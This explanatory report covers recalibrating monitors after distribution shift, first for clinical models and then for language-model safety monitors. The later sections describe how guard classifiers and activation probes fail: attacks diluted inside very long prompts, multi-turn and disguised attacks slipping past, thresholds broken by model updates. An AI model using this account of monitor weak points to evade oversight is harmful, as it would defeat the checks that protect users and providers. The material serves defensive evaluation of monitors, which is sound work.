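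Weighting also works poorly when only a few training cases resemble the site's patients. Suppose children make up 1% of 1,000 training patients and half of the site's patients. Each of the ten children gets a weight of 50 and each adult a weight of about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the 1,000 weighted patients carry as much information as about 40 equally weighted ones. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single heavily weighted case can dominate the result, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance.

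The weights are also hard to estimate for images and other high-dimensional inputs, as *Mandoline* (2021) points out. Much of the existing theoretical work assumes that the weights are bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

### A bound on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error at a new site:

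site error ≤ training error + ½d + λ + sampling error.

The training error is how often the model is wrong on cases like those it learned from.

The divergence d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of the same type can differ between the training hospital and the site. Suppose two sepsis models disagree about 2% of patients at the training hospital and 32% at the site. The training labels barely distinguish between them, but at the site the choice matters a great deal. Half of d is the largest such difference for any pair of models, so here it is at least 0.30. The site can estimate d without outcomes by training a classifier to tell the two places' cases apart. The estimate of half of d is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two places' cases. This estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right.

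The term λ is the lowest error, summed over both sites, that any single model of this type could achieve. If a fast pulse points to sepsis at one hospital and to a harmless drug effect at the other, and no other input separates the two situations, λ is large. Training on the first hospital's labels will then not produce a good model for the second. Calculating λ requires outcomes from the deployment site.

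The sampling error covers the uncertainty in estimating d from m unlabeled cases per place. It is

4 × √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m],

where v measures how flexible the model type is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

Adaptation should therefore succeed when the places look similar and one model could serve both. The bound is nearly useless for predicting how well a model will do at a particular site. For a linear model with nine inputs (v = 10), 10,000 unlabeled cases from each place and δ = 5%, the sampling error alone is 0.57. In the breast study, a simple classifier could tell tissue from Granada and tissue from BRACS apart with an AUROC of 1.00. Such complete separation makes ½d close to 1, so the bound cannot rule out a model that is wrong every time. Yet the models still ranked malignant slides well in Granada, so a large d does not prove that a model will fail.

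The bound is also too easy to satisfy when events are rare. If 3% of cases are events at one hospital and 1% at another, a monitor that never raises an alarm has error rates that add up to 4%. If the model type includes such a monitor, λ is at most 4%, but a λ that small isn't evidence that one monitor could detect the events at both hospitals.

### Making the features match

The bound inspired many methods that try to reduce d by changing the model's features, which are the numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. These methods try to give the features the same distribution in both places, in the hope that a classifier trained on one will work on the other.

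The simplest method, local normalization, rescales each feature separately and needs only unlabeled cases. The site subtracts the feature's local mean and divides by its local standard deviation, which corrects for a device that reads 5% too high. Many image networks have batch normalization layers that do this internally with averages stored during training, and a site can replace those averages with ones from its own unlabeled images.

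Matching each feature separately does not match the relations between them. Sun, Feng and Saenko proposed correlation alignment (CORAL) for this purpose in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015). It works as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the features in the training data (C_train) and at the site (C_site), and add a small constant to the diagonals for stability.
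2. Multiply the training features by C_train^(−1/2), which removes their correlations.
3. Multiply the result by C_site^(1/2), which gives them the site's correlations.
4. Train a new classifier on the transformed features with the original labels, and use it at the site.

CORAL's transformation took less than a minute on a laptop for features with 4,096 dimensions. However, it removes differences in correlation between sites whatever their cause. If sepsis raises both pulse and temperature, the two will be more closely correlated at a hospital with more sepsis, and CORAL will remove that difference just as it would remove one caused by equipment.

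Adversarial training uses two networks with opposing objectives. A discriminator predicts which site a case came from, using features produced by the other network. The feature network is trained to make these site predictions less accurate while still supporting accurate predictions on the labeled training cases. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance.

A classifier can be wrong on every case at a site even when the training and site inputs have been matched perfectly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a single input. In the training data, the input is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and a case is an event if the input is above −0.5. At the site, it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a case is an event if the input is below 1.5. An alarm that sounds only between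 −0.5 and 1.5 is right for every case in both sets. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every site input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the events are now in the upper half of the training set and the lower half of the site set. A classifier that is always right on the shifted training data will therefore always be wrong at the site. In the bound, d has fallen to zero and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

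The site could not detect this without labels. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a model to new features cannot lower λ and may raise it. In their examples, ordinary training on the original data often did better than matching the features.

Zhao and colleagues also tested adversarial training on images of handwritten or printed digits, adapting a model from one collection to another in which the digits had different frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the original collection kept improving, so a site without labels for its own data would not know when to stop training.

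### Matching features where the event is rare

Matching a model's features closely across two sites is harmful when their base rates differ. Suppose a network is trained in New York, where 34% of chest X-rays show pneumonia, and a developer matches its features perfectly to those from Indiana, where 1% do. The network must then flag the same share of images in both places. If it flags the correct 34% in New York, it also flags 34 of every 100 images in Indiana. At least 33 of those are false alarms, because matching the features has made about a third of Indiana's healthy lungs look diseased.

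Base-rate correction from the scores cannot fix this afterward. Both places now have the same score distribution, so the estimation methods described earlier would also give a base rate of 34% for Indiana.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

training error + site error ≥ ½ × (D_outcome − D_feature)²,

where D_outcome is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two places' base rates and D_feature is the distance between their features. It holds whenever D_outcome is at least as large as D_feature. With 34%, 1% and a perfect match, the two errors add up to at least 8%. Counting alarms gives the much higher figure of 33%, and the researchers acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when the base rates differ.

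Zhao and colleagues suggest matching the outcomes as well as the features. A developer could first reweight the New York images so that 1% of them show pneumonia, but this requires a reliable estimate of Indiana's pneumonia rate.

Local normalization only partly matches the distributions, but it can do similar damage. Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in patients without the event and 3 in patients with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of events and flags 7% of the other patients. A developer sets this threshold on data in which 30% of patients have the event, and expresses it as a number of standard deviations above the mean of those data. At a site where 1% of patients have the event, local normalization lowers the threshold to 0.4 and raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to 35%, even though the marker's distribution within each group is unchanged.

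When the site's base rate is higher than the developer's, the errors are missed events. If the developer's rate was 1% and the site's is 30%, the threshold rises to 3.3 and sensitivity falls from 93% to 38%. The same could happen within one hospital if it recalculated its averages during an outbreak.

### Entropy minimization at test time

A site that has only the model and a stream of unlabeled cases can let the model adjust itself as it runs. The best-known method, Tent, assumes that a model suited to its data makes confident predictions. It measures confidence by entropy, which for a predicted probability p is

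−p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy minimization changes the model slightly to reduce the average entropy of its predictions on a batch of local cases, then repeats this with the next batch. The entropy of a binary prediction is highest when the predicted probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The method usually adjusts only the scale and offset in the normalization layers, which limits how far the model can drift.

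The assumption suits a classifier that has to name the one object in a picture, but it poorly suits a monitor for rare events, where many correct alarms have probabilities well below 50%. At a site with a 1% base rate, a patient with a 20% risk may be one of the most urgent cases on the ward. Lowering that prediction toward 0% reduces its entropy, while raising it increases the entropy until the prediction reaches 50%. A model can reach zero entropy by predicting "no event" for everybody, and it would be right 99% of the time. Staff who read the score as a probability are also better served by an accurate 20% than by a confident but wrong 1%.

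### Fine-tuning on local labels

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on local cases with known outcomes. The site adjusts the existing parameters in small steps and, in a large network, may freeze all but the last layers. It then sets the threshold using separate local cases. Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that learns directly how the inputs relate to the outcome at the site, so it can correct a concept shift.

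In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared fine-tuning with simpler options at four hospital groups (trusts) in the British health service. Their small neural networks used blood tests and vital signs to predict which emergency patients had COVID-19. They trained a network at each trust and tested it at the others in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold reset on local cases, and after fine-tuning on half of the local training data. The target was a sensitivity of 85%. The table gives results averaged over the networks trained at other trusts.

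| Trust | AUROC as it was | AUROC after fine-tuning | Sensitivity as it was | Sensitivity with local threshold | Sensitivity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning worked best. It did give the highest AUROC, but the gain was never more than 0.02. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from changing the threshold alone, as expected when a model already ranks local patients well, though a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. The Bedfordshire results are very uncertain because only 29 of its test patients had COVID-19.

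The networks used "as they were" had received some adaptation. Yang and colleagues assumed that hospitals could not share their preprocessing, so they normalized the inputs at each trust with the mean and standard deviation of its own test patients. The study does not show how much accuracy a network would lose without this local normalization. A hospital also could not normalize inputs this way on its first day of using a network.

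This choice may also explain why a network trained on pooled data from all four trusts had a lower AUROC than the imported networks at three of them, even though its training data included local patients. The researchers normalized the training data after pooling it but normalized the test data separately for each trust, so local patients' data may have been on different scales in training and testing.

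The typical failure of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from the original data as it adjusts to the new data. A monitor could lose its ability to recognize a rare kind of event if the local labels include no examples of it. Yang and colleagues used small training steps to reduce this risk but warn that these may not be enough when the site's patients are very different from those in the original data.

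If the original data are available, the developer can train on both sets instead and minimize

α × site error + (1 − α) × training error.

Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts weight from the many original labels to the few local ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the local error by at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ), so a smaller α is justified when the places are more similar. In their tests on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using either set alone or weighting every case equally.

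### General methods from DomainBed to 2026

Developers would prefer to train a model once, on data from many places, and have it work everywhere. By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for this, usually with good results in their own experiments. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing these methods on several image collections. When they tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialized methods, none of those methods was clearly better. In the WILDS experiments of 2021, which used more realistic data, CORAL and other specialized methods also brought no consistent improvement.

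Larger pretrained models have since helped more than those methods, but most of the drop at new locations remained on the wildlife cameras. Pathology now has foundation models, which are networks pretrained on up to millions of slides from many hospitals. Hernandez and colleagues used four of them in the breast study, so their results are a recent test of whether broad pretraining makes local correction unnecessary.

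Researchers set a threshold on the BRACS dataset to catch at least 94% of slides with atypical or malignant tissue. At that threshold, specificity was 48% to 53% on BRACS but between 0% and 7% in Granada, where sensitivity stayed at 97% or more because the models flagged nearly every slide. Benign slides scored higher in Granada than on BRACS. The higher scores probably came from how the hospital prepared or scanned its slides, since a classifier could recognize the hospital even from fat, which has no diagnostic content.

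The table gives the specificity in Granada at the BRACS threshold after each of four corrections. Erasure removes the direction in the features that best distinguishes the two sites, and the model is then retrained. Color normalization changes the images themselves.

| Foundation model | Uncorrected | Local normalization | CORAL | Erasure | Color normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3% | 7% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
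| H-optimus-1 | 7% | 12% | 7% | 9% | 19% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| UNI2 | 0% | 45% | 13% | 44% | 1% |

Local normalization was the only correction with a statistically clear gain for all four models, although other corrections worked better for some models. It left specificity at 12% or less for three of the models. UNI2 had a large gain, but its sensitivity fell from 100% to 87%. Of the hospital's 118 slides, 50 were benign, so UNI2 with the correction cleared about 22 benign slides and missed about nine of the 68 that needed attention.

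Much of that gain probably came from lowering all the scores relative to the old threshold. The AUROC for separating benign from atypical slides rose by only 0.01, and the AUROC for separating malignant slides from the rest did not change. Setting a local threshold also left specificity low. When the researchers used 100 local slides to set a threshold that would catch 90% of lesions, specificity on the remaining slides averaged between 23% and 45%, depending on the model.

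Adversarial training, tried only with Virchow2, raised the model's specificity in Granada from 3% to 17%, with a sensitivity of 95%. It adapted the model using unlabeled slides from another collection, HISTAI, not the hospital's own. On HISTAI, specificity was 22% without correction. Adversarial training raised it by 10 percentage points and local normalization by 6, but both slightly worsened the ranking of malignant cases. Color normalization lowered specificity to 15%.

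A pathologist selected the Granada slides for the study, so more than half contained atypical or malignant tissue. The results therefore do not show how local normalization would perform where such tissue is rare and the local averages come almost entirely from benign slides.

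## Monitors of language models under changed traffic and changed models

Chatbot monitors score prompts or responses that come from different sources. A site in this setting may be one customer's traffic, conversations much longer than those in the training data, another language, or a new version of the chatbot.

### Guard classifiers and probes

A guard classifier reads text. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. A provider can also prompt a general language model to do the same job. Either way, a second model has to read all the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

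An activation probe avoids most of that cost. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers at every layer, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = (1/n) × sum over tokens of (w · x),

where n is the number of tokens, x is the list of activations for one token and w is a list of learned weights. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. The best probes for Gemini, Google's language model, were about as accurate as a language model with instructions, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

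Every update to the chatbot changes a probe's inputs, even if users send the same prompts, because the probe reads the model's activations. The update doesn't affect a guard classifier that reads only prompts.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. The team trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and set the thresholds on other short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by attaching whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

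| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages over all tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 10, each ordinary token scores −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. A 100-token prompt in which half the tokens are harmful averages 4.5. With 900,000 tokens of code attached, the average drops to almost −1. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but the small weights of so many ordinary tokens still add up. The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the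 highest one, so code elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute it.

The attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have let it catch more of the long attacks. Error rates at a single threshold don't show how many more. The linear probe looks less promising because it hardly distinguished long attacks from long harmless prompts, flagging 0.9% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts.

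Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it required 22 times as many resources as training on short ones. Changing the design required fewer, but using the highest score can cause false alarms because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that took the maximum score over single tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

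### False-alarm limits on real users' prompts

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can still count as more harmful than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a miss counts as about 100 times as harmful.

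The false-alarm rate also depends on what a customer's users ask about. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company that teaches network security could therefore see about ten times as many false alarms per prompt as other customers.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts gives the same false-alarm rate on another. On four open chat models, they studied four detectors that read the model's internal signals and a fifth that measures how unusual the text is. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. The table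 gives the results for a linear probe, with detection averaged over 12 types of attack.

| Chat model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

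The study's main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful examples. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. A threshold set on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but the researchers calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

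This is partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless examples used to build MTK and the linear probe. The calibration prompts were new, but they came from a source that the linear probe had learned to score as harmless. A developer who calibrates on the same source as the training data is therefore likely to set the threshold too low.

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the linear probe's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to about 3–5%. Detection fell, as the last column shows, but the probe's ranking did not change. The earlier, higher detection rates came with 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as the limit allowed.

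The loss varied widely between attack types. With the ToxicChat threshold, MTK on Llama 3 detected 96% of one type of attack and 0.2% of another, although its AUROC for the second type was 0.918. This can happen if nearly all attacks of that type score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. On Llama 2, detection of the same type rose from 11% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A provider that knows only the AUROC, or only the average detection rate, could miss such a gap. At a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

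### Drift detected but not corrected

Leong (2026) studied guard classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Two were small models based on DeBERTa, and the others were Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which are about 100 times larger. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the earliest ones in the stream. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the test raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

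But the changed prompts were mostly harmful, so the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%. Real changes are usually much smaller. In a simulation with one of the small classifiers, at least 20% of the traffic had to change for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

One set of changed prompts was in Singlish, the mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore. On this set, it took an average of 94 prompts for changes in Llama Guard's scores to trigger an alarm, the longest delay in the study. This is weak evidence about other languages, because 20% to 30% of the Singlish texts that Leong reviewed were refusals from the model that was supposed to write them, and because the experiment measured changes in the scores rather than lost accuracy.

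After an alarm, Leong tried to correct the classifiers with conformal calibration, using importance weights to make the old labeled cases resemble the new ones. Leong aimed for lists of possible labels that would include the right one 90% of the time. The table shows how often the lists included the right label when the changed prompts were paraphrased harmful requests.

| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
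|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers because the old and new prompts were too easy to tell apart. The weights came from a second classifier, which used hundreds or thousands of internal features and separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every old case therefore got the same minimum weight of 0.1, so reweighting had almost no effect. On a different set of changed prompts, a collection of real attacks, compressing the features to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

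Even accurate weights may not suit this problem, because all the old labeled cases were harmless and all the new ones were labeled "harmful". The old cases therefore contained no information about how the classifiers score harmful prompts. In addition, a list that contains both labels always counts as right, and Leong did not measure how often the corrected lists contained both.

The drift test also needed recalibration. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic also included code, creative writing and long conversations, and fell to 2.6% after Leong reset its threshold on that mixture. Leong had already removed the prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. These included 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so a service for novelists that used this classifier would have a serious false-alarm problem even without drift.

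### Updating the model under a probe

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a provider updates a language model without changing its probe or threshold. They used 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cases. For each case, they trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. The table shows five of the cases.

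| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Attacks detected, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first chat version | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |
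| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates. In the last row, almost all false alarms disappeared, but half of the correct alarms were lost too. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in all 18 cases.

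A model update can raise a monitor's false alarm rate without changing how the monitor ranks prompts. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean harmless score. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 tests.

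The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. Eight of these 11 failures were in a group of nine cases in which most updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the chat models received prompts without their usual formatting. The other three were among the remaining nine cases, which are closer to normal use because they cover later updates and training steps and give chat models the right format. The difference between the groups may come from the kind of update or from the formatting.

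A provider can find these failures without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim compared several checks across layers of the models in the first group. An estimate based on the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores identified 92% of the failures and raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases. A rule based on AUROC identified only 2% of the failures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test identified 97% but also raised an alarm in nearly half the cases where the false-alarm rate had not changed much.

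Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases in the first group, but it did not always restore detection. After the Mistral base model was updated to a chat model, the probe detected 35.1% of attacks at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. The update had therefore made the ranking slightly worse among the highest scores, where a 1% threshold lies. For the other models, detection was close to its earlier level or higher.

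The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, the reset threshold was so high that the probe detected less than 2% of attacks.

Live traffic is a riskier reference for resetting a probe's threshold. One method moves the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of all prompts as before the update. Like prediction alignment, this suppresses correct alarms when the share of harmful prompts has risen. In the experiments, a rise in that share from 1% to 5% cut detection to between 20% and 32%.

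### Carrying one probe to another model

A probe cannot normally move to an unrelated model, because each model has its own internal features and often a different number of them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to get around this by describing each case by its distance from a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For safety monitoring, the method works as follows:

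1. Run the same 600 anchor prompts through both models.
2. For each new case, join the activations from all layers into one long vector u, and calculate its angle to each anchor's vector v, which is arccos[(u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)]. Average these angles over the tokens of the response.
3. Train a probe on the 600 angles from the first model, using labeled cases.
4. Apply the probe unchanged to the angles from the second model.

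The second model needs no labels. The researchers tested how well the method identified unsafe model responses, using Llama Guard 3's judgments as the true outcomes. The table gives the AUROC on two collections of prompts.

| Where the probe came from and where it was used | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Moved between six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
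| Moved to OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Moved to Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Moved to GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Transfer worked fairly well among the six models but was much weaker for two of the three outside families. The BeaverTails results for the outside models are imprecise because no more than 4.8% of those models' responses were unsafe. A separate task gives clearer evidence that transfer can fail. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a math problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe missed.

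Changing the prompts along with the model made safety monitoring harder. A probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.65 on another model's responses to Toxic-chat prompts, and the reverse transfer, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, had 0.80. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false-alarm rate. The method may save a provider from training a new probe, but the provider must still set a threshold for the new model and find labeled cases to check that the probe ranks harmful responses above harmless ones.

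### Differences from hospitals and factories

A language-model provider can isolate the effect of an update by running thousands of stored prompts through both versions of the model. This is easier than isolating the effect of a new scanner at a hospital, which would have to scan the same patients twice. A busy service might also need only seconds to collect the 299 harmless prompts required to support a 1% false-alarm limit, though they have to come from the traffic the monitor will be used on.

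The provider can also rerun stored harmful prompts to immediately measure how an update affects detection of known attacks. Stored prompts are less informative about a new customer, whose users may make different kinds of harmful requests. Finding those requests requires labeling the customer's own traffic, where they may be very rare.

The largest difference from medical monitors such as sepsis alarms is that users can change their behavior to avoid detection, for example by rewording a request that a chatbot blocked. Kramár and colleagues' rolling-window probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42% of attacks that the researchers had disguised. Detection rates measured on last year's attacks may therefore overestimate how well a monitor detects new ones.

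This also weakens every correction that assumes event cases look the same as before. If alarms become less frequent after a threshold change, there may be fewer harmful requests than the old data predicted, or the same number in a form that the monitor scores low. Only a review of unflagged messages can distinguish these explanations, which is slow. If 0.05% of messages are harmful and the monitor catches 80% of them, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unflagged messages to find one it missed.

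## When recalibrating a safety monitor is warranted

A site can apply most of the corrections described so far without learning why its monitor was wrong. This convenience is also a danger, because a correction can improve a monitor's measured calibration and still make people less safe. The argument for recalibrating has four premises:

1. The monitor's probabilities are wrong at this site.
2. The cause is a lasting and legitimate feature of the site, such as an older population, and not a fault or a passing disturbance.
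3. The local labels are true, and the site has enough of them to estimate the correction.
4. The correction lowers the expected harm from misses and false alarms together, not merely the number of alarms.

If all four are true, the site should recalibrate. Any one can be false while the others are true, and the site then needs a different remedy or none.

### Whether the monitor is wrong

An apparent calibration error may be due to chance. Suppose a monitor's probabilities for a site's first few hundred cases add up to 14 events, and 20 occur. A perfectly calibrated monitor would show an excess at least that large about 8% of the time. Among 100 hospitals with perfectly calibrated monitors, about eight would see such an excess and might recalibrate unnecessarily.

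Test conditions may also differ from live use. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside a hospital's medical record, reports a silent trial of 12 models for laboratory tests. In a silent trial, a model scores live cases but staff don't see the scores. The models' AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower in the trial than on past records. The researchers suggest that the data may have drifted, some archived data were not available to the live models, and the live inputs did not correspond exactly to the archived ones. A hospital that recalibrates a model on archived records may therefore be correcting for inputs that differ from those the model receives in live use. The hospital should also check that it defines the event being predicted as the developer did.

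### Reflexive recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues use the term "reflexive recalibration" for any mathematical adjustment made after finding miscalibration without considering its cause. Their main example is Model X, which Hospital A developed to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds Model X miscalibrated and recalibrates it on its own patients, producing Model X*. The miscalibration occurs because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumors differently, so the calibration results alone aren't enough to determine which model is better.

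| Pathology practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's practice is typical, and B's is unusual | X in most places |
| Hospital B's practice is typical, and A's is unusual | X* in most places |
| Both practices are common | X or X*, depending on a hospital's own practice |
| Three different practices are common | X, X* or a further model, depending on a hospital's own practice |
| Hospital A's practice is typical, and B is about to adopt it | X, even at Hospital B |

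Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that adopting X* reflexively would probably cause outright harm if Hospital B's practice is unusual or about to change. But this conclusion partly depends on other hospitals using X*, which suits Hospital B's own practice in every row except the last. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using a local correction at other hospitals than against making one. Before recalibrating for its own use, Hospital B mainly needs to know whether its pathology practice will last.

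Before recalibrating a model, a hospital also needs to know whether its pathology practice is sound. If Hospital B differs because its pathologists overlook signs of aggressive cancer, a recalibrated model will fit their mistakes, and its good calibration will make the mistakes harder to notice. The hospital should correct the pathologists' errors first.

A site can't infer the cause from its base rate either. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centers, 31% of whom had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, Austria, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, even though 44% of patients there had the disease. A base-rate correction would have multiplied the predicted odds by about 1.7, when the factor needed to correct the average was about 0.35.

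Finding the cause of a dataset shift can save other sites from having to collect outcomes. In models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy, family history of prostate cancer had a different weight in different settings. Researchers recorded even harmless cancers in elderly, distant relatives, while clinicians tended to record only remarkable cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young close relative. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinical records than in research data. Any hospital that knows how its staff record family history can use this finding.

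Before recalibrating, a site should ask whether the cause of the shift is legitimate and how it has affected the model, as two cases from Mayo Clinic show. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Shift Happens*, report that a vendor's program for detecting strokes on CT scans found only one of ten known strokes. Mayo uses a quarter of the industry's standard radiation dose, which changes the images' signal-to-noise ratio. The low dose protects patients, so the program should adapt to it, but a new threshold will help only if scans with strokes still score higher than other scans. In the other case, an algorithm broke when a vendor's software update changed the format of some results. Recalibrating on the garbled inputs would have been a mistake, because the correction would have become wrong as soon as somebody repaired the format.

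### Local validation and 5,000 intensive care units

Studying every site separately may be impossible. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that evaluating a sepsis model separately at each one would take too much money and time. Small units also have too few events. A five-bed unit that is always full, with an average stay of five days, treats 365 patients a year. If 10% of them develop sepsis, the unit would take more than five years to observe the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a suggested minimum for a calibration curve.

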